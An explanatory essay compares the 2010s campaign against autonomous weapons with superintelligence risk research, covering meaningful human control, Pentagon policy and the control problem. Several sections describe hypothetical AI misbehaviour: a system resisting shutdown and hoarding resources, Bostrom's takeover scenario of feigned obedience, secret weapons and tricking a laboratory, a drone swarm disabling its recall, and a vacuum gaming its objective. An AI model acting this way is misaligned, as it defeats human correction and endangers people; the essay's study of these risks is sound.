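# Superintelligence risk research and the 2010s campaign against autonomous weapons

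## Who were the two groups, and what did each want to prevent?

During the 2010s, two groups warned that machines could escape human control. One campaigned for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners call them "killer robots". The other group studied superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, and feared that such an AI could wipe out humanity or permanently take power from it.

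Both groups formed between 2000 and 2014 and wanted to act before the technology they feared existed. The campaigners came mostly from human-rights and disarmament organisations and took their case to the United Nations. The researchers came mostly from philosophy, mathematics and computer science and worked in a few small institutes. The two efforts were largely separate, though a few people and one organisation, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), worked on both problems.

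### The campaign against autonomous weapons

Some weapons already fired without a human decision when the campaign began. The Phalanx gun on American warships and Israel's Iron Dome shoot down missiles or shells that arrive too fast for a person to react. The political scientist Frank Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, called such defences automatic rather than autonomous because they repeat preprogrammed actions within tight limits and fire at objects. An autonomous weapon would operate for long periods in open, changing surroundings and find its own targets, which could include people. Sauer, who favoured a ban, conceded that the distinction is artificial because autonomy comes in degrees. In 2016 he knew of precursors and demonstrators but no finished autonomous weapon.

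Academics organised first. In early 2007 Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, noticed the military's interest and spent six months reading US Air Force plans. According to Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009), he saw the danger in people giving "dumb" machines the capacity to kill, not in super-intelligent robots taking over the world. In September 2009 he founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Rob Sparrow. New Scientist, as quoted on ICRAC's website, described the four as a robotics expert, a physicist, a bioethicist and a philosopher.

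At first they asked states only to start discussing arms control for military robots. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) proposes discussing a ban on armed autonomous systems, limits on the range and weapons of remote-controlled ones, a ban on putting nuclear weapons on any unmanned system, and a ban on robot weapons in space. At a workshop in Berlin in 2010, a majority of participants voted for a longer statement along the same lines. Some of the others would not endorse it, and ICRAC recorded disagreements over ethics, policy and political strategy.

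Sharkey later compared these years to "shouting down a wind tunnel". That changed when organisations with experience of winning treaties took up the subject. According to the politics blog Duck of Minerva, the British group Article 36 was the first non-governmental organisation (NGO) to suggest an outright ban, in April 2012. Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* dates the founding of the coalition to 19 October 2012, when representatives of seven NGOs, including ICRAC, met in New York.

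A month later Human Rights Watch and a clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity* (2012), a fifty-page report on the weapons. The report rests largely on international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. This law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Human Rights Watch concluded that fully autonomous weapons could not meet these standards. It added that machines lack the human qualities that sometimes restrain soldiers when the law does not, and that courts would struggle to hold anyone accountable for an unlawful killing. It therefore asked governments to ban the weapons before anyone built them.

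Two days after the report came out, the US Department of Defense issued its first public policy on autonomy in weapons, too soon for it to be a reply. The policy required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over lethal force but, as Sauer pointed out, did not settle what "appropriate" meant.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (the Campaign) held its first conference in London on 22 April 2013 and launched publicly the next day. About 65 people from 30 organisations attended, and the Campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham (2013), recorded their remarks in *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*. Many of them had worked on similar campaigns before. Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997 for her part in the campaign against landmines, recalled that a few dozen NGOs had begun that effort in the same city twenty years earlier. Human Rights Watch, which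 coordinated the Campaign until 2021 (Stop Killer Robots, *Steering Committee*), had helped to win the landmine treaty of 1997 and the cluster-munitions treaty of 2008. The organisers meant to repeat the method, with a broad coalition of NGOs and a core of sympathetic governments.

Sharkey gave the conference six reasons for concern. He said robots could not tell soldiers from civilians, could not judge proportionality, and could not be held accountable for what they did. War might look bloodless to the side that owned the robots, though not to the civilians under attack. The weapons would spread in an arms race. Finally, nobody could know how swarms from opposing sides, each running secret programs, would behave when they met, and they might start a conflict that neither side intended.

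Other roboticists disagreed with Sharkey about the law. Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology argued that robots feel neither fear nor anger and so might one day treat civilians better than soldiers do. According to Robohub's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013), he and Sharkey nevertheless agreed in 2009 that autonomous robots were not ready for the battlefield. They disagreed about what later machines could do. This was a problem for the Campaign, because better software could in principle answer an objection about bad aim. The people in London recognized this. Asaro reported that his workshop preferred to argue from rights, saying that it is immoral to let a machine decide to take a life, however accurate it is. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch expected the moral argument to prevail.

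Goose acknowledged that armies might acquire the weapons in "5, 10, 20, even 30 years". He thought this made it harder to persuade people that a ban was needed, but easier to achieve one, since no government yet had an open policy of building the weapons.

Wareham recorded broad agreement that a human being should control every attack, but other questions remained open. These included whether a ban should cover police forces as well as armies, and whether it should extend to tear gas or to ship defences that shoot down missiles and never aim at a person. Control also had to mean more than having a person present, since someone who simply presses a button when a red light comes on adds little. Article 36 soon named this stricter standard "meaningful human control". Drones were contentious, as activists against armed drones had come to the conference but the Campaign decided not to seek a ban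 on them. Its lawyers also put off defining a fully autonomous weapon, because negotiators usually agree on definitions last.

### How the issue reached the United Nations

Governments took up the issue quickly. In the spring of 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for national moratoria. Twenty states spoke about his report at the Human Rights Council on 30 May, and only the United Kingdom publicly opposed a ban. The main talks then moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose member states meet in Geneva.

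The CCW is a framework treaty for weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Each of its protocols deals with one type of weapon. The fourth, which banned blinding lasers in advance, encouraged campaigners most. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Sauer, who counted 123 member states in 2016, called the CCW's deliberations notoriously slow. Both of the treaties that Human Rights Watch had helped to win were negotiated outside the CCW, after talks inside it had failed or fallen short.

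On 15 November 2013, 117 states agreed to hold a four-day meeting of experts on "lethal autonomous weapons systems". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning* claims much of the credit for drawing attention to the issue. The dates support that claim fairly well, though an organisation raising money has reason to make it. A year after the coalition formed, a subject that had occupied a small circle of specialists was on a diplomatic agenda. The coalition had grown to 48 organisations in 23 countries.

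The experts met in May 2014. Sharkey (2014), in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission*, announced that ICRAC had achieved the first part of its founding aim, which was to start an international discussion. It had not yet achieved a ban. ICRAC also reported that Williams led a protest in Geneva because the organisers had invited no women as experts.

### Research on existential risk

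An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics are possible examples, and some of the people who built this field did not start with AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the oldest of the institutes, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Within about three years, by the institute's own account, Yudkowsky had realised that it might not, and the institute turned to what researchers now call alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. It took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its approach was mathematical, and EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*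 gives its mission as developing "formal tools" for designing and analysing general-purpose AI systems.

In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. Anders Sandberg (2024) wrote an insider's history of it, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, which he warns is neither complete nor unbiased. The institute brought philosophers together with computer scientists, mathematicians and economists. At first it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because the institute relied on grants for that subject. AI was one of several topics at a 2008 FHI conference on global catastrophic risk, where Yudkowsky spoke.

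Bostrom turned his attention to AI while writing a book about existential risk in general, which he started in 2009. The chapter on AI kept growing, and an early manuscript was circulating among the guests at FHI's first conference devoted to AI in January 2011. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind, spoke there. FHI hired two technical researchers on AI safety in 2011 and 2012. In December 2012, two months after the NGOs met in New York, Oxford hosted a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do.

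The chapter became *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, a bestseller in 2014. The main danger it describes is a highly capable system whose makers have given it the wrong goal. Such a system could resist correction and gather power, because power would help it reach almost any goal, and people might then be unable to regain control. Researchers call that outcome an AI takeover, and it could happen without malice or weapons.

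The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened at Cambridge in 2012, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, became its founding executive director. Five people, including the physicist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, founded FLI in March 2014.

These institutes had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that ranks causes by expected good per unit of effort. FHI shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism, but the movement's money came to it late. Sandberg traces 60 per cent of FHI's funds before 2017 to a school within Oxford University, and most of the rest to an insurance company and private donors. In 2017 and 2018, Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, made the grants of £1.6 million and £13.3 million that let FHI expand. The foundation had also given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022.

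### The two groups compared

| | Campaign against autonomous weapons | Research on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm feared** | Unlawful killing of civilians, machines deciding who dies, an arms race, accidental war | Human extinction, or permanent loss of power to an AI |
| **When** | Within 5 to 30 years; precursors already in service | No agreed date; usually decades away |
| **Who would cause it** | States and their armed forces, later perhaps armed groups | An AI system with the wrong goals, and the developers who built it |
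| **Members' professions** | Human-rights and disarmament campaigners, lawyers, some roboticists and philosophers | Philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists, economists, physicists |
| **Forum** | The CCW in Geneva, the Human Rights Council, national parliaments, the press | University and independent institutes, academic conferences, books, online forums |
| **Remedy** | A treaty against developing, producing and using the weapons | Research on alignment; later also work on how to govern AI |

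Each column covers people with different aims. The Campaign was a coalition whose members had different reasons for joining and different ideas of what a ban should cover. Its aim has also shifted. On its *About Us* page, Stop Killer Robots now calls for a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons, on behalf of more than 300 organisations. The researchers differed at least as much. DeepMind's founders wanted to build AGI. MIRI now holds that the only reasonable course is to stop AI development until someone has solved alignment. Many people at FHI, which closed in April 2024, worked on other subjects, such as pandemics and population ethics.

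In 2013 the two groups had little contact. The participant list appended to Wareham's account of the London conference includes none of the existential-risk institutes, although FHI was only an hour away in Oxford. Their absence is weak evidence because the meeting was for NGOs, but people from Harvard Law School, the Geneva Academy and the London School of Economics did attend. FLI did not yet exist, but in 2015 people from both groups signed its open letter against autonomous weapons.

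## What did each side mean by losing control of a machine?

When the campaigners warned that people could lose control of machines, they meant that a weapon could attack without a person making the decision, even if it hit exactly what its commander wanted. Superintelligence researchers who gave the same warning meant that a system could pursue goals its makers did not intend and nobody could correct it, whether or not it carried a weapon.

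### Meaningful human control

Article 36, which had already called for a ban, set out the campaigners' standard in an April 2013 commentary on British military policy. The commentary, *Killer Robots* (2013), also asked for a positive duty under international law to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. That November, CCW members met to decide whether to take up the subject. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) asked them at what point human control over a weapon stops being meaningful.

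Diplomats adopted the phrase before anyone had answered the question. UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, noted that many speakers left out the words "over individual attacks". Some might then mean control over a whole weapon system, and others control over certain functions, such as choosing a target. Without those words, an army could claim to control a weapon it had tested thoroughly, even if nobody decided on any particular attack.

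Article 36 (2016) gave its fullest account of "meaningful" human control in a paper by its managing partner, Richard Moyes. He argued from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control, and that pressing a button when a computer prompts it is not control, as campaigners had already said in London. He concluded that some human control is necessary and that it has to be substantial. Critics complained that "meaningful" was vague, and Moyes replied that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states agreed on what control required.

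He argues that international humanitarian law addresses people, not machines. The people who plan an attack must apply the rules to a specific target at the time, and call the attack off if circumstances change. Each attack therefore needs its own human judgment, and a machine may not go on to the next attack without one. This objection does not depend on how well the machine recognises a civilian, so better software does not answer it.

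Moyes acknowledged a weak point in the argument. One attack may include several strikes on several targets, and the law does not define exactly where an attack ends. He feared that armies would define "attack" so broadly that a single judgment would cover a whole operation. He wanted states to adopt the new standard partly to prevent this.

Moyes listed four elements of control:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
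- accurate information about the aim, the weapon and its surroundings
- timely human judgment, with a chance to intervene
- accountability

On this account, control comes in degrees. In equally complex surroundings, a commander has less control over a weapon that searches a larger area for a longer time. Moyes did not say how much of each element is enough.

Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without meaningful human control. Under that definition, banning such weapons is equivalent to requiring that humans keep meaningful control, as Sauer also observed.

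### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to supply the missing theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They adapted an account from the philosophy of free will, on which a person is responsible for an action only if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone acting from a phobia fails the first test, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. They treated a machine as part of the process by which people decide and act, and turned the two tests into conditions for control.

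They called the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, even when circumstances change. If children are at the target, the system must detect them, and it must hold fire if their presence is a reason for the commander to do so. A good record does not prove that a system meets this condition. The philosophers cite an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly but was relying on the snow behind the wolves, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

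The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what it can do. Then nobody meets both parts of the condition, and the weapon is out of control even though everyone acted in good faith.

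This theory gave the Campaign only partial support. The philosophers agreed with Sharkey and Asaro that existing robots could not track the reasons that the law of war requires. But Asaro wanted a human operator to decide on each attack close to the time it happens, and the philosophers did not think this was always necessary. A highly autonomous future weapon might still be under meaningful human control if the technology and the institutions around it improved enough.

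They also denied that human control of a weapon makes an attack right. A commander might know that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and use it anyway for an unlawful attack. Both conditions for control hold, because the weapon serves her reasons and she understands what she is doing. The theory therefore helps establish who is responsible for an attack, but it cannot replace a rule about which attacks to forbid.

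### The Pentagon's standard

US policy defines an autonomous weapon in nearly the same way as the campaigners but sets a different requirement. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the January 2023 revision kept that wording.

A person can exercise judgment well before an attack. A defence of the policy in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, mainly argues that the human decision to authorise force before a weapon is deployed is what matters, since even existing conventional weapons do not have continuous human oversight. Sauer saw a loophole in the policy because officials might decide that in some circumstances the appropriate level of judgment is none.

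In IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, the physicist Mark Gubrud argued that people had mistaken the directive for a policy of caution, when it allows human judgment to be removed from the decision to kill. Senior officials must certify a weapon that selects and kills people without human intervention. "Semi-autonomous" weapons don't need this certification, and Gubrud pointed out that they include missiles that search a wide area for their targets, as long as a person has chosen the group of targets.

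The Pentagon does not dispute that the directive leaves such weapons legal. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the policy in 2023, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). He called that year's changes relatively minor. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the revision was not radical but judged the directive inadequate. The 2023 definition, which DefenseScoop (2023) quotes, covers weapons that need no further input to attack, even if an operator can override them.

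According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive again within 90 days and to review it every year. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that AI systems in service should be "robust, steerable, controllable". CSIS explains controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action, which is closer to the researchers' concern than the phrase "human judgment" is. Just Security still described the update as pending in July, and no new text appears to have been public by early December. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee's draft defence bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, so the old phrase may outlast the revision.

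### The control problem

To superintelligence researchers, losing control means that a system gets the wrong goal and then nobody can correct it. They call this the control problem.

The first part is familiar to engineers. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The robot meets its formal requirement, but the requirement was wrong. A mathematical proof that the software meets its specification would not reveal the mistake, because nobody can prove that the specification captures what people want.

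If a vacuum cleaner does the wrong thing, its owner can switch it off and try again. The second part of the problem arises when a system can plan well enough to take being switched off into account. A system that chooses the actions most likely to complete its task has a reason to avoid anything that would stop it, including being switched off or given a different task. It may also gather resources for the same reason, the danger Bostrom described in *Superintelligence*. Researchers call a system without these tendencies "corrigible". In 2015 this was an argument about how systems capable of such planning would behave, and Russell and colleagues presented it as a subject for research.

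None of it requires a machine to be angry or conscious. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who worked on both problems, made the same point about weapons when he addressed the CCW in 2015. He recalls the talk in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He used a chess program to explain autonomy. People write the program but do not choose its moves. Someone presses "start", the game soon reaches a position that nobody has seen before, and the program calculates which enemy piece to take. An autonomous weapon selects its targets in the same way, using camera images taken after launch. Russell described this as complicated calculation, with "no evil intent, no self-awareness".

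The comparison also shows how the two problems differ. A chess program makes its own decisions, so it is autonomous in the sense that mattered to the campaigners. But it can only move pieces on a board, and no move will stop its owner from closing the program. The researchers feared systems with a much wider choice of actions, including some that would interfere with the people in charge.

### Where the 2015 research agenda put the two problems

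*Research Priorities* covers both problems, in separate halves. It accompanied an open letter on AI research that FLI published in January 2015, six months before its letter against autonomous weapons.

The first half is headed "Short-term research priorities". Under "Law and Ethics Research", an item called "Autonomous weapons" contains questions about whether such weapons can comply with humanitarian law, whether a ban could work, and how to define meaningful human control. Weapons come up again under "Computer Science Research for Robust AI", where the subsection "Control" covers the technical work of keeping people in charge of vehicles and weapons, for example when a self-driving car hands control back to its driver.

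The second half, "Long-term research priorities", covers superintelligence. This half also has a section called "Control", but it is about systems that avoid shutdown or acquire resources and does not mention weapons.

Both sections use the phrase "meaningful human control". The short-term section summarises its problem as "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?", which would also describe the long-term problem equally well. Russell and colleagues evidently saw a technical connection, since they organised the engineering research in both halves under the same four headings (verification, validity, security and control). They did not extend that connection to law or policy.

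The Campaign welcomed the agenda. Its *Artificial intelligence research call* quotes at length the agenda's questions about weapons and control, all from the short-term half, and leaves out the material on superintelligence. It also notes that Heather Roff, a member of ICRAC, had spoken about autonomous weapons at the FLI conference in Puerto Rico that led to the letter. Roff later helped develop the ideas in Moyes's 2016 paper, under a grant from FLI. Article 36 also responded to the letter, restating its demand that human beings apply legal and moral reasoning before each attack.

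### One drone swarm, four cases

To see the difference, suppose a commander releases a thousand small armed drones over a district to destroy enemy armoured vehicles. CSIS judged in 2026 that no army had yet fielded drones that could do the whole job on their own, from planning a route to choosing how to strike, though Russia had come closest.

| Case | Does a person decide each attack? | Does the swarm do what its commander intended? | Can the commander stop it? |
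|---|---|---|---|
| **Obedient and supervised** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Obedient and unsupervised** | No | Yes | No, because contact ends at launch |
| **Malfunctioning** | No | No | Yes, if the recall signal works |
| **Pursuing a goal of its own** | No | No | No, because the swarm acts to prevent it |

The obedient, supervised swarm alarms neither group much if its operators have enough time and information to judge every target, which is hard with a thousand drones. If the operators only watched a map and could veto a strike, the campaigners would object, and the swarm would still count as an autonomous weapon under US policy.

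The unsupervised swarm is the Campaign's central case. Even if it destroys only armoured vehicles, as the commander wished, nobody has judged any individual attack. Russell worried more about what someone could do with such obedient machines. He imagined a shipping container holding a million tiny drones, each with a few grams of explosive. Since none of them needs an operator, one person could release them all with orders to kill every man of fighting age in a city. Article 36 would say that nobody controlled those attacks. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, the killer might well have been in control, because the swarm acted in line with his reasons and he understood it. The machines do exactly what their user intends, so the attack is a crime committed with a very powerful weapon and not a case of the control problem.

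Malfunctions worry both the campaigners and armies. The drones might mistake tractors for armoured vehicles, or the enemy might deceive their sensors. The 2012 directive, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, calls the result an "unintended engagement" and aims to minimise it. Many people could die, or two such swarms could start the unintended conflict that Sharkey feared. Superintelligence researchers would recognise the wrong specification or false assumption behind the error, but this swarm does nothing to stop people from correcting it. The drones return if the recall signal works, and otherwise they stop when their batteries run out.

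The swarm with its own goal is the one that alarms superintelligence researchers most. Suppose its developers trained it to destroy as many vehicles as possible, and it can plan far ahead. A recall would lower the total, so it disables its receivers. It might also spare a supply route so that the enemy sends more vehicles to destroy, much as the vacuum cleaner dumps its dirt to clean it up again. Small drones like these could hardly plan this well, and the researchers expected such behaviour from far more capable systems, which might have no weapons. The campaigners' rule would forbid this swarm too, because no person decides on its attacks, but it would not apply to an unarmed system with the same defect.

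## Why did superintelligence researchers mostly set existing weapons aside?

People who feared that a drone swarm might pursue its own goal worried more about the goal than about the drones. Bostrom, MIRI and the foundations that supported superintelligence research wrote little about the weapons armies were building in the 2010s. They thought that a superintelligence could make better weapons, that it would be dangerous even without a body, and that money and effort would do more good elsewhere.

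### A superintelligence could make its own weapons

In the sixth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described how an AI might take over. Programmers build a "seed AI" that can improve itself. They do most of the work at first, but the AI eventually becomes better than they are at designing AI, and each improvement helps it make the next. Once it is far more intelligent than people, it secretly forms a plan. It behaves obediently while it gathers money, computing power and human helpers over the internet, and acts openly only when nobody is strong enough to stop it.

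The open phase might begin with an attack, using a weapon the AI has invented and secretly spread around the world. Bostrom imagined microscopic factories that all start work at a set time and produce nerve gas or "target-seeking mosquito-like robots". The robots resemble the tiny killer drones in *Slaughterbots*, the film FLI released three years later, although in the film people launch the attacks. Bostrom gave the robots half a sentence and added that such an AI could probably think of a more effective way to kill. He also described a takeover without an attack, in which the AI covers the planet with solar panels, reactors and rocket launchers, and people die from the loss of their habitat.

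Bostrom did consider existing weapons. His table of an AI's possible "superpowers" includes hijacking military robots, and he named military drones among the developments that could help an AI control the world. But he doubted that any of these developments would make a difference. Hacking human weapons might be "unnecessarily slow" for a machine that could build its own equipment at the molecular scale, and one human accomplice might be all the help it needed. In a scenario he took from Yudkowsky, the AI designs proteins, emails the DNA sequences to a commercial laboratory, and gets someone, by payment or trickery, to mix the vials that arrive by courier. The mixture forms simple machines, which then build better ones.

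In a 2017 post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, Kyle Bogosian urged readers not to work for a ban on autonomous weapons. He responded to the worry that a hostile AI might take over such weapons by arguing that a very advanced AI would have many other tools, including manipulation, biotechnology and robots of its own making, and "would probably not be limited by human precautions". He added that safety researchers seldom proposed making the world less vulnerable to a superintelligence, because they assumed that nothing could stop one once it reached the internet. His other arguments, about war and arms races, did not depend on superintelligence.

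This argument holds only for an AI far above human ability. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he called a skill a superpower only if it substantially exceeded what the rest of civilisation could do combined. A machine that good at technology would not need anyone else's drones. One only as good as the best human engineers would need time, laboratories and staff to invent a new weapon. Until it had one, it would have to rely on whatever it could hack, buy or persuade people to use, which might include armed drones.

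If AI went from human level to superintelligence in days, existing weapons would hardly matter, but if it took years, they might matter a good deal. Bostrom thought a fast or medium-paced rise more likely than a slow one, though he could not rule out a slow one. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a report from GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Open Philanthropy grew out of, treated the speed as highly uncertain. It noted that chess programs took decades to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. It also suggested that narrower AI might change the world, and the risks, before anyone built a fully general system.

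Critics also questioned how intelligence turns into physical power. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the reading group quoted, asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) criticizes arguments for a sudden takeover because they typically leave out the physical steps and present catastrophe as the default outcome.

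Bostrom wrote that nobody can know the details of a takeover, and that any plan people can invent only sets a lower limit on what a superintelligence could do. This is a fair reply to someone who finds a flaw in the mosquito robots, but it makes the claim very hard to test. Even if he is right and a superintelligence would not need existing weapons, having more of them around could still affect the chance of a takeover.

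### Danger from intelligence, not from robots

In "Superintelligence" (Bostrom 2009), a short answer to the website Edge's yearly question and not the later book, Bostrom wrote that humans are dominant because of their brains, not because of strong muscles or sharp teeth. If that is true of people, we can learn little about how dangerous an AI is from the weapons it has.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made the same point for the general public in *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, which lists as a myth the idea that robots are the main concern. The real concern, according to FLI, "isn't with robots but with intelligence itself", when that intelligence has the wrong goals. FLI argued that a misaligned superintelligence would need only an internet connection, even if nobody could ever build a robot. It could make money on financial markets, manipulate political leaders, and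 pay people to do its physical work without their knowing whom they served.

The researchers also had a reputation to protect. FLI complained that newspapers illustrated stories about AI risk with armed metal monsters, which made many AI researchers roll their eyes. Such pictures suggested that the worry was about machines becoming conscious and turning evil. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, tried to correct that impression in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), explaining that an AI might wipe out humanity as a side effect of using all available resources for its goal. He mentioned military drones once, alongside Siri and Google's search engine, as examples of practical systems that AI scientists know how to build. A researcher who wanted computer scientists to take the control problem seriously therefore had good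 reason to leave armed robots out of the explanation, though neither FLI nor Muehlhauser gave this as a reason for ignoring real ones.

The same FLI page lists autonomous weapons as the first of two ways in which AI is most likely to become dangerous. FLI argued that their makers would design them to be very hard to switch off, so that an enemy could not disable them, and that people "could plausibly lose control of such a situation". This differs from the control problem because the designers make the weapon hard to stop on purpose. But FLI also wrote that the danger from weapons grows as AI becomes more intelligent and autonomous, which links it more closely to the control problem. FLI's point about robots was that a superintelligence does not need them, which is compatible with thinking that armed robots are dangerous.

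### Where money and effort would do most good

Open Philanthropy judged each cause by how much was at stake, how few people were already working on it, and whether more work would help. It made AI a major priority in 2016 on these grounds. Explaining the decision in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky gave at least a 10 per cent chance that "transformative AI", which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. He thought the stakes were high enough to more than make up for the low probability.

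Measured this way, existing weapons looked like a smaller problem. Karnofsky recognised that robotics could have "major implications for the future of warfare or policing", but he thought most of the cause's importance came from transformative AI. He never mentioned autonomous weapons by name, but he worried that terrorists or authoritarians could do nearly limitless damage by misusing transformative AI. He also thought near-term questions, such as how to limit the misuse of drones, might be a useful starting point for work on those larger dangers.

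Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015) summarises Bostrom's view that research with near-term relevance would probably find money anyway. He therefore advised donors to favour stranger problems that nobody would have to face until human-level or superintelligent AI existed, even if those problems were unlikely ever to arise. The notes do not mention autonomous weapons, although the conversation went beyond AI to arms races in nanotechnology, biological warfare and how to slaughter fish humanely. The notes don't show what Bostrom thought about a treaty on autonomous weapons, but his advice would have counted against funding work on one.

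80,000 Hours, an organisation that helps people choose jobs by how much good they can do, gave the weapons more attention. Miles Brundage's 2017 *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* listed detailed questions about them, including which types were likely to appear, whether private citizens might obtain cheap ones, and whether greater precision would outweigh the risk of arms races and accidents. Brundage named the Campaign and UNIDIR as places to work. But he ranked short-term policy work lower because it had already received more attention, and valued it partly for the experience it offered. He estimated that less than 10 per cent of work on AI policy dealt with the highly capable systems of the future.

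That estimate supports his claim that long-term policy was neglected, but it does not show that every question about weapons got enough attention. Most of the campaigners were studying humanitarian law and the protection of civilians. Hardly anyone in either group was studying whether autonomous weapons could start a war between great powers. Ruhl (2022) later made this argument to donors in Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*. He wrote that "killer robots" attracted far more publicity, but that the largest organisations concentrated on humanitarian issues and the few people who studied other risks had even less money. A funder who saw a busy campaign and assumed it covered the whole subject would have missed this gap.

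Some also doubted that a ban could work. Ruhl himself did not think a treaty was the most promising remedy, and Bogosian expected states to keep any weapon vital to their security. In the 2014 reading group, one participant proposed a treaty on superintelligence modelled on the landmine and cluster bomb treaties. Another replied that the United States had refused to sign the landmine treaty because it found the mines too useful, and that their usefulness was "a rounding error" beside that of superintelligent AI. A state could also hide an AI project far more easily than a nuclear one, since the AI project needed only computers and a few researchers. These were comments by individuals, not the view of an institute, but they show that people in this circle knew about the campaigners' earlier victories and doubted that the same method would work for AI.

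Funders were wary of regulation in general. In 2015 GiveWell called it premature to advocate rules for AI, because the risks and the options were poorly understood. Karnofsky thought that regulation might slow useful technology or drive research underground. He also feared that if he paid people to talk about misuse, they would have an incentive to draw as much attention to it as possible. That worry applied to the Campaign, whose strength was drawing attention to a danger until governments acted. But GiveWell and Karnofsky were writing about AI as a whole, and neither argued that a treaty on one type of weapon would do the same harm.

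The Future of Life Institute (FLI) supported such a treaty but otherwise shared the preference for research. On its myths page, it wrote that the best policy was to speed up safety research and not to impede the technology. FLI has since changed its mind about the technology, and in *Our Position on AI* (2024) it opposes developing any AI that poses large-scale risks to humanity.

### Researchers who did write about military systems

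Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher known for his work on the control problem, began his argument in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2014) with military systems. He argued that military and economic competition was pushing developers to build autonomous machines quickly, and that these machines would tend to behave antisocially unless their designers took great care. He proposed a technical remedy, in which engineers would build limited systems that they could mathematically prove safe, then use those to develop more powerful ones.

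GiveWell's 2015 report contains another exception. Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy and now runs the AI company Anthropic, was concerned about an AI that planned or even managed a country's whole military strategy. If one country expected a rival to get such a system, that alone could upset nuclear deterrence. Amodei suggested that this might be among the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI, though also among the hardest to address. On his advice, GiveWell wrote that weapons and social control might matter as much as loss of control, and that neither MIRI nor FHI had made them a major focus. GiveWell's statement is the best evidence from the time that the neglect was real, since it comes from people close to both institutes who wanted to support this kind of research. GiveWell did, however, distinguish Amodei's concern, military strategy run by AI, from the autonomous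 weapons that concerned the Campaign.

A participant in the reading group had a similar worry in 2014 about an AI that was better than everyone at war but at little else. Such an AI would not be a superintelligence, but it might be impossible to stop in time if it worked inside a national military.

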